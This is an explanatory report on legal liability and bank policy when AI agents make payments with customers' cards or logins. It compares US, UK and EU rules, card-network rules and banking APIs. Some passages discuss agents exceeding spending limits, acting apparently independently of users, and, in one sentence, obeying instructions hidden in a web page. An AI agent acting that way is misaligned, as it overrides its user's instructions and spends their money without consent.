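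Regulation E doesn't mention AI agents, and its references to a "person" are hard to apply because software isn't one. A court could treat the agent's provider as the person who received the password. It could also treat the agent as the customer's tool, much as the Ninth Circuit did with Comet under a different law, and conclude that the customer initiated the payment. Under either reading, the customer bears the loss when the agent exceeds its instructions. The tool reading matters most for a local agent that never receives the password because the customer has already logged in.

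### Credit cards and Regulation Z

Regulation Z limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines use as unauthorised if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. State law generally determines whether someone had authority. Apparent authority can exist when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may use the card, even if the cardholder privately set a limit. Justia's *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* confirms that the $50 cap doesn't cover charges by someone with apparent authority.

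The commentary gives the same example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority, with the same result. A customer who gives an agent their card is therefore probably liable to the bank for the $180 grinder, unless they had already told the bank to stop the agent. But if a stranger orders online using only the details printed on the card, the bank can't charge the customer even $50.

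Credit card customers with a complaint against a shop can also raise it against the bank. The purchase must exceed $50 and must generally have taken place in the customer's state or within 100 miles of their address, and the customer must first try to settle the matter with the shop. State law decides where an online purchase takes place. Complaining to the bank helps a customer whose grinder arrives broken more than one whose agent chose the wrong model, since in the second case the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

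Goodwin expects some customers to try anyway. Regulation Z also lets them dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, and a person who dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to describe the purchase that way. The shop would then pay for the agent's mistake or the customer's change of mind.

Regulations E and Z may protect customers differently when someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them. Regulation E's commentary protects a customer if a person obtained the access device through fraud, but this attacker never obtains it. Regulation Z's commentary also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which fits the attack better. No regulator appears to have ruled on this, but on the wording alone a customer would be safer letting an agent use a credit card than a bank account.

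A business has less protection for transfers from its bank account. Under the commercial code that US states have adopted, it is generally bound by an unauthorised payment that passed a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed with its bank.

### Consent in the UK and the EU

Under *Rights and Obligations in Relation to the Provision of Payment Services*, part of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must give consent in the form agreed with the bank. The EU test is essentially the same, because the UK regulations put an EU directive into national law (explanatory note to *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, 2017).

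The UK test has no equivalent of the US exclusion for a person who received the password. For the $180 grinder, the customer can argue that they consented only to a payment under $80. The bank can reply that it received consent in the agreed form, for example because the agent entered the right password and the customer approved a prompt on their phone.

If the customer denies authorising the payment, *Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* requires a UK bank to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. A login record showing that someone used the customer's credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented.

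Customers can still lose this protection if they give the agent a password. UK customers must follow their bank's terms and take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe. They normally lose at most £35 to an unauthorised payment, but they bear the whole loss if they broke these duties intentionally or through gross negligence. A bank could argue that typing a password into an agent's settings was an intentional breach. The customer could answer that a well-known company with a secure password store was a reasonable place to put it.

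UK lawyers haven't settled which argument should win. Malcolm Dowden, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), says the difficulty is that someone must work out whether the agent exceeded its authority before deciding who pays. In July 2026 the Treasury opened a consultation in which it acknowledged that the rules may not suit agents. That month Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked whether an agent is really a tool, which would leave its user liable for everything it does.

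| What happened | US bank account | US credit card | UK bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger used the agent | Bank pays above the cap | Bank pays above $50, or all of it for some online orders | Bank normally pays above £35 |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | Customer pays | Customer probably pays | Disputed |
| The agent followed vague instructions badly | Customer pays | Customer probably pays | Customer probably pays |
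| The customer regrets the purchase | Customer pays | Customer pays | Customer pays |

The table covers only claims between the customer and the bank, and assumes that the customer gave the agent access and hadn't told the bank to end it. The shop may still take the grinder back, and in the UK and the EU it usually must if the customer cancels an online order within 14 days of receiving it. Purchases that customers regret are therefore a much smaller problem there.

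US lawyers also disagree about how settled their law is. Goodwin calls the legal position between customer and bank "largely settled", but Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* finds no clear answer about who is responsible for an incorrect payment. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes a gap in Regulation E, which distinguishes authorised from unauthorised payments but has no category for payments where an agent exceeded its permission.

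Goodwin's reading is more convincing when a customer handed over a password or card, because the commentary addresses almost exactly that case. FBT Gibbons's criticism is more about whether the rule is fair than what it means. A parent who lends a card to a teenager can judge how far to trust them, but a customer has little way to estimate how often an agent will misread a price. US law is mainly unsettled on tricked agents and on the customer's claim against the agent provider. Goodwin agrees that the second question is open and will depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

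### New rules, promises and disclaimers

Visa published rules for payments by AI agents on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Under the 24 October edition, as Chargeflow describes it, a registered agent provider must obtain the cardholder's consent, buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for anything the provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment.

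An agent that pays $180 against an $80 limit would therefore break Visa's rules, but the cardholder would be responsible for the payment. Visa can remove the provider from its programme, but that doesn't refund the cardholder. The rules don't explain how a bank should apply this responsibility in a dispute. But under the CFPB's guidance on Regulation E, a network's less protective rules don't reduce a bank's legal obligations, so a thief's purchase with a debit card remains unauthorised even if it went through a registered agent.

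Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, and its requirements for them are in separate programmes. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the payment processor Worldpay, describes the division of losses between shops, banks and agent providers as largely unresolved beyond straightforward fraud.

American Express has made the most generous promise: in April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would cover eligible customers for charges caused by an agent's error. The customer must have authorised a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. A GUI agent that uses a card saved at the shop wouldn't qualify. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as something the company will offer "in the future".

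The promise would clearly help when an agent exceeds an $80 limit. It may also cover vague instructions. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the example of a customer who asks for a quiet hotel room under $250 and gets one beside a busy street. To decide such claims, American Express will need to define "error" clearly enough to distinguish it from a customer's regret. The company also hasn't said whether it will absorb the cost or recover it from the shop.

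Agent providers have mostly kept out of the chargeback process. Under OpenAI's guidance for its checkout protocol, the shop is the merchant of record (the company legally selling the goods), so it handles refunds and chargebacks. UCP does the same. Under the ChatGPT Wallet terms, OpenAI also doesn't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. That disclaimer is easier to defend because the wallet's users approve each purchase, and must approve it again if an important detail changes. It would be much harder to defend for an agent that buys without asking.

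A disclaimer about chargebacks doesn't necessarily prevent a customer from suing the agent provider for breach of contract. But the customer in this example overspent by about $100, and few people would sue over that. Large shops can negotiate contracts that make the provider cover its agent's mistakes, but Goodwin expects small shops to lack the bargaining power. The provider is in the best position to reduce these mistakes, so making it pay when an order breaks a recorded limit would be fairer and more useful than leaving the loss with the shop that sold the grinder.

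In November 2026, the European Commission proposed rules on how consumers give agents permission to make contracts, as part of a Digital Fairness Act. When first using an agent, a consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet set conditions such as a maximum price, or none. The proposal doesn't decide who pays for a chargeback, but a record of the consumer's choice would be useful evidence in one.

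All these protections depend on how the agent pays. FBT Gibbons points out that x402, a system that lets agents pay with stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value), gives customers no right to a chargeback. If an agent used x402 to buy the $180 grinder, the customer would have to ask the shop for a refund.

### Whether better records help the customer

Better records can work against account holders. A shop facing a $180 claim without a mandate has only a weak log and may refund the money, whereas a shop with a mandate can produce the customer's signature. Chargeflow advises shops to keep proof of consent for such disputes. The signature looks the same whether the customer read the screen carefully or approved it while distracted, so a bank may treat a careless approval as an informed one.

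Records can also support the customer's claim. A record of an $80 limit and a $180 charge proves the complaint, whether or not the customer seems honest. If a mandate to buy one grinder expired at 3 p.m., it didn't authorise an order at midnight. Such records matter because banks sometimes refuse claims on poor evidence. The CFPB found that one institution summarily rejected disputes from customers who had bought from the same merchant before. A dispute would fit that pattern if a thief had used the customer's agent at the customer's usual shop.

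The reply works only if customers can get the evidence. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* observes that the records Visa requires show what a company processed, but not why the agent chose it. The agent provider holds the original request and may be the party at fault, so it shouldn't be able to withhold the conversation from its user. The app where the customer approved the mandate could keep a copy on their phone, along with the shop's receipt.

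Banks also shouldn't treat a missing mandate as a sign of dishonesty, since a customer whose agent clicked through an ordinary website never had one. Regulation Z already bars card issuers from automatically denying a claim of unauthorised use just because the customer didn't supply a requested document.

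## Banking, where both ways have been tried

Bank customers have used outside software with their accounts for more than twenty years, mainly to see all their money in one place. At first, the software logged in to the bank's website with the customer's password, much as many GUI agents do now. Large banks in Europe and the United States later moved much of this traffic to APIs. In the autumn of 2026, AI agents tried to log in with customers' passwords, and banks began blocking them.

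### Budgeting apps and borrowed passwords

Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to show how much they spend on coffee. Under the older method, called screen scraping, the app gets the answer like this:

1. The customer types their bank username and password into the app.
2. The app passes them to a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid or Yodlee that connects many apps to many banks.
3. The aggregator's server opens the bank's ordinary login page and submits the password.
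4. A program opens the account pages and copies the dates, amounts and shop names out of the HTML.
5. The server stores the password and repeats the visit, often every night, to keep the figures current.

The bank saw a correct password arriving from a data centre. It could often recognise a big aggregator by its network addresses, but it couldn't tell which app the data was for or whether the customer still used that app. It also couldn't limit the aggregator to reading data, because the same password gave access to the page for sending money. If a customer deleted the app, their password might stay on the aggregator's server and the nightly logins might continue until the customer changed it.

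When a bank blocked an aggregator's IP addresses, it cut off every app that relied on that aggregator. In November 2015, The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo were interrupting the flow of data to popular budgeting sites, and the banks' own customers noticed.

Scraping had advantages for those customers. It worked at small banks that would never build an API, and it could copy anything the customer could see, including loan balances and interest rates. A new app didn't need any bank's permission to start. But the connection broke whenever a bank redesigned a page or asked for a login code.

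### Europe's certificates

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, gave licensed firms a right to reach a customer's payment account if the customer agrees. A firm can get a licence to read account information, to start payments, or both. Since September 2019, technical rules under the directive have also required these firms to identify themselves to the bank with a certificate, a signed electronic file that a supervised certification company issues. For a fictional budgeting firm, the main contents would be:

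```
Firm:            Budget Example SAS
Authorisation:   PSDFR-ACPR-12345
Role:            PSP_AI
Regulator:       ACPR (France)
Public key:      [the firm's public key]
```

The `AI` in the third line stands for account information. A firm allowed to start payments has the role `PSP_PI`. Either kind of firm presents its certificate when it opens the encrypted connection and uses its private key to prove that the certificate belongs to it. A second kind of certificate lets it sign individual messages.

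The cryptography resembles Web Bot Auth, but the bank also learns from the certificate that a financial regulator has licensed the firm. With Web Bot Auth, anyone can publish a key for signing web requests. The regulator has most of the power to choose who connects, because the bank can't insist on a contract first and may refuse a licensed firm only for objective, documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access. The bank must report any refusal to the regulator.

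Outside firms must identify themselves whether they use a bank's API or the interface its customers use. The rules let a bank either build an API for these firms or admit them through the customer interface. A bank that builds an API must also keep the customer interface open to them as a fallback, unless its regulator grants an exemption because the API works well and firms use it widely. If five requests in a row get no answer within 30 seconds, a firm may presume that the API has failed and switch to the fallback. It must then take only the data its service needs, log what it accesses and, if the regulator asks, justify its use of the fallback.

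A European bank can therefore tell which company is reading its web pages. This works because the scraper, unlike a local agent, runs on the company's servers, where the company can protect its private key.

The European rules also let a firm read the account whenever the customer asks, but no more than four times a day on its own initiative unless the bank agrees to more. A licensed firm that starts payments must carry insurance or a similar guarantee. If it starts a payment the customer didn't authorise, the bank refunds the customer first and can recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. An agent provider in the US has no comparable duty when its software types a customer's password.

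### Tokens and consent dashboards in the United States

US banks moved to APIs mostly by private agreement. From about 2017, the largest banks signed contracts with aggregators to replace stored passwords with OAuth, which lets customers log in at the bank and choose which accounts a budgeting app may read.

The bank can then list the connection on a consent dashboard, a page that shows each connected app and the accounts it can read. Wells Fargo launched one, called Control Tower, in 2018. A customer can disconnect the budgeting app there without changing the password or disconnecting a tax program.

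The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collected data from aggregators before proposing a national rule in 2023. Screen scraping fell from roughly four fifths of their attempts to reach accounts in 2019 to about half in 2022, while APIs that don't use the customer's password grew from under 1% to about a quarter. Most of the remaining attempts used APIs that still relied on the password, so moving to an API doesn't by itself end password sharing. By 2025 the Financial Data Exchange, which writes the main US standard for these APIs, counted 114 million connections, though one person may have several.

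The UK's competition authority ordered the country's nine largest banks to build a common standard. The standards body recorded 66.8 million API calls in 2018 and nearly 6 billion in 2020.

APIs also let banks measure the load. According to a JPMorgan memo that CNBC reported in July 2025, aggregators sent the bank 1.89 billion requests that June, about 730 a second, and customers had prompted only 13% of them. The other 1.6 billion or so came from software refreshing its data in the background. The bank could attribute its traffic precisely enough to argue about it, and soon afterwards to charge for it. The figures include no comparison with scraping, so they don't show that APIs reduced the load.

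There is much less evidence on revocation. The published figures mostly cover the number of connections and calls, not how many customers have used a dashboard to end a connection or how quickly the data then stopped flowing.

### What the outside firms gave up

An API returns only the fields its owner includes. PSD2 covers payment accounts, so it gives a European budgeting app no right to read a customer's mortgage or pension. In the US, each bank could leave out details that its website displayed, such as the interest rate on a savings account. An app that compares savings rates needs that detail, but the bank has little reason to supply it.

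A scraper could also keep working when an API failed. The CFPB's final rule of October 2024 required a bank's interface to answer at least 99.5% of requests properly each month. If requests arrived steadily, an interface could meet that standard and still be down for more than three hours a month, not counting scheduled maintenance. The European fallback addressed this problem, but only for firms that had kept their scrapers working.

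Consent also expires. European customers originally had to prove their identity to the bank every 90 days to keep an app connected, and many app companies complained that they lost users each time. The EU extended the period to 180 days in 2023.

The bank's control over access to accounts is the drawback that most resembles today's disputes over agents. In 2019, PNC, a large US bank, made a security change that stopped many customers from linking their accounts to the payment app Venmo through the aggregator Plaid. PNC suggested that they use Zelle, a rival payment service it owns jointly with other banks. PNC had a serious security argument, because aggregators held its customers' passwords and account numbers. But the customers lost a tool they had chosen, and the bank gained from the substitute.

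In July 2025, JPMorgan told aggregators that it would start charging for API access. Forbes reported that the proposed prices would cost Plaid about $300 million a year, more than three quarters of its 2024 revenue. Plaid agreed in September to pay an undisclosed amount. By November, according to CNBC, JPMorgan had deals with the companies behind more than 95% of the requests. JPMorgan has real costs to recover from handling 1.89 billion requests a month, but aggregators have little power to bargain over the price because they can't get its customers' data elsewhere.

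### Two unfinished sets of rules

Section 1033 of a 2010 US law entitles consumers to the financial data that companies hold about them. The CFPB's 2024 rule would have required companies to provide a free API to firms the customer had authorised. Each authorisation would have lasted up to a year unless the customer renewed it. The rule would also have barred those firms from using the customer's password to access the API.

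Banks sued on the day the CFPB issued the rule. Under new leadership, the bureau reopened the rule in August 2025 and asked for comments on fees, security and who counts as a consumer's "representative". A narrow definition could exclude the companies that run agents. On 29 October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering.

Even the 2024 version would have given agents only part of what their users want. It covered data, including the account details needed to set up a payment, but didn't require a bank to make a transfer an agent requested.

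The EU is replacing PSD2 with a directly applicable regulation and a new directive. On 27 November 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on both. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal would require nearly all banks to offer a dedicated interface and would end the duty to maintain a permanent fallback. Banks would also have to give customers a dashboard for withdrawing permissions. Outside firms would therefore rely more on APIs, and on regulators to ensure that banks keep them complete and running.

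### What banks detected in October 2026

People familiar with the matter told the news site Axios that major US banks were finding outside agents inside customers' accounts (Mills, *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, 22 October 2026). They said that some agents had contacted call centres or had appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

Mills explains that customers had generally given these agents permission and a login, against most banks' rules. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) quotes Mills making the same point about "a lot of cases". In the coverage, "unauthorized" therefore often means that the agent had the customer's approval but not the bank's.

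The claim that agents exceeded their instructions is harder to assess. According to Mills, many banks can't tell whether a user directed what an agent did. One executive had trouble telling agents apart, and telling an agent sent by a customer from one that had got in without permission. A bank that sees only the login session doesn't see the user's instructions, so if an agent phones the call centre about a fee, the bank can't tell whether the user told it to get a refund or it is acting on its own.

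EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report. It adds that Axios listed JPMorgan, Wells Fargo, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley as reacting to the risk but didn't say that each had confirmed an incident. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), apparently a Reuters story from the next day, supports the part about blocking. In it, two people familiar with the situation said that major banks had been stopping outside agents from operating in accounts and making transactions. Another person, in the banking industry, said that customers had shared logins in some cases and that banks typically caught and blocked the resulting transactions.

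Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents but did not confirm any harm, and a spokesperson told Mills that it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". So there is good evidence that agents were using customers' logins and that banks were blocking them, but only weak evidence that agents were disobeying the people who sent them.

Charles Schwab, a brokerage, came closest to giving a count of blocked agents. It was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Its chief executive, Richard Wurster, receives a daily report of blocked agents. He called the number "not many" and, as quoted by Dunya News, attributed it to how people use agents in their financial lives. The report can include only agents that Schwab recognises. Muse should be among the easier ones to spot because it runs in the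 cloud, while local agents could be missing from the count.

### Blocks, warnings and official routes

Several of the announcements came within a week of each other in mid-October. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank wouldn't give access to just any outside agent, and its finance chief said services that share customers' credentials were insecure. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes how those two banks followed. Most of the companies still allowed outside software some way to read an account, but not to move money from it.

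| Company | What it restricts | What it offers or plans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Some credential-sharing services that let agents move money | A safer way for agents to connect, still in development | EconoTimes |
| Citi | Agents logging in or making transactions in its digital banking | Limited read-only access through certain open-banking providers | Albu |
| Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits | Protocols on who is liable, with a person approving money that leaves the account | Albu |
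| Charles Schwab | Outside agents, including Muse | Authorised connections that read balances, and its own assistant, Charley | PYMNTS |

PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that Royal Bank of Canada went at least as far, blocking personal agents from direct access to online banking and its other digital properties. In November JPMorgan extended its restrictions to agents using its credit cards.

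Other companies put the risk on the customer. In October, Bank of America emailed customers asking them not to share passwords with AI agents and warning that if they did, "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access". Keverenge (2026) points out in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* that the warning doesn't override federal protection against genuinely unauthorised transfers.

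In November, similar language appeared in banks' terms. Citi's new user agreement cautions customers against using outside agents on its website and app, and holds customers responsible for what those agents do, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). Four days later, PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Wells Fargo had given its customers a similar warning. These warnings are gentler than a block because customers can still choose to use an agent. But they don't give customers a safer way to do so, and someone who wants an agent to pay the electricity bill can still give it access only by sharing a password.

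American Express also warned customers whose agents sign in with their credentials. Its official route is more developed than the banks', since customers can link a card to a verified agent that pays with a token. In April 2026 it published its specifications for linking accounts, recording what the customer wants and supplying payment credentials, but it was still developing the specification for registering agents, on which the rest of the programme depends.

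### The deposits at stake

Banks have a commercial reason to distinguish between reading an account and moving money. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, and an agent could move a customer's spare cash to an account that pays much more. At 4% instead of 0.1%, $10,000 earns an extra $390 a year. Few people move money back and forth by hand to collect that, but an agent could do it every day.

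The sums are large for the banks too. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that it would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings, to pay 3% interest on the $1.6 trillion they hold in deposits that earn none. The economist also warned that losing such deposits could affect the wider financial system, because banks use them to fund loans.

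Both US lenders and their critics connect agents with the movement of deposits, and the lenders raised the issue with regulators themselves. A ban on moving money protects cheap deposits and also prevents the worst thing a hijacked agent could do, so the policy alone doesn't show which reason mattered more. The banks' own products are better evidence. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building a cash sweep called Smart Cash. If JPMorgan lets its own software move a customer's idle cash but refuses an outside agent that has a separate credential, a spending limit and the customer's approval for each transfer, security will be a much less convincing explanation.

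Albu says regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. Officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an autonomous system and who is liable when it goes wrong. In research by PYMNTS, 37% of AI power users already treated AI as their main tool for managing their finances, but consumers wanted an agent to ask before it completed a purchase. Bank of America's plan to have a person approve payments would suit that preference if customers could approve them on their phones without redoing the task by hand.

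### What shops can copy

European banks show that a service can require identification without first moving every visitor to an API. A shop could likewise ask cloud agents to sign their requests to its ordinary pages, and let them use those pages when its API lacked a function or stopped working. That would give the shop a reason to maintain the API, because agents would otherwise go back to clicking through the website.

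The move from scraping to APIs worked for budgeting apps because they only needed to read data, which the new APIs allowed. Agents are using the login page again partly because they need to do things that the read-only connections don't allow. Similarly, a shop that offers an API for searching its catalogue but not for checking out should expect customers to find products through the API and buy them with a GUI agent.

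Consent dashboards are the easiest part of banking's approach for other services to copy. A shop that already issues tokens needs little more than a page that lists them, with a button to cancel each one.

The licensing system would be much harder to copy. A bank can rely on a certificate because a regulator has examined the firm, and the firm can appeal to that regulator if the bank shuts it out. Shops have no equivalent authority, so they would have to rely on card networks, content delivery networks or a voluntary registry, any of which may have commercial interests. A licence also suits a company that handles thousands of customers' payments better than a person running an open-source agent for their own shopping.

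Banks also had an easier technical task than online sellers do. A transaction has a date, an amount and a description at almost any bank, so a few standards could cover most of what budgeting apps needed. Online sellers need to describe more varied details, such as a grinder's colour, a concert seat's restricted view or a sofa's delivery slot. The Commission estimated that European banks still spent about €2.2 billion building their interfaces. Small shops will mostly have to get an interface from a platform such as Shopify, which makes many of the decisions about access for them.

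Finally, banks had reasons to cooperate that many shops lack. Scraping loaded their servers and left their customers' passwords with other companies, and banks often had to refund the customer after a theft. Banks also use shared data, for example to check a loan applicant's income through an account at another bank. A shop gains less from helping an agent compare its prices with a rival's. But a shop can take more risks, because it can cancel a mistaken order before the parcel ships, while a bank may be unable to recover a transfer a minute after sending it.
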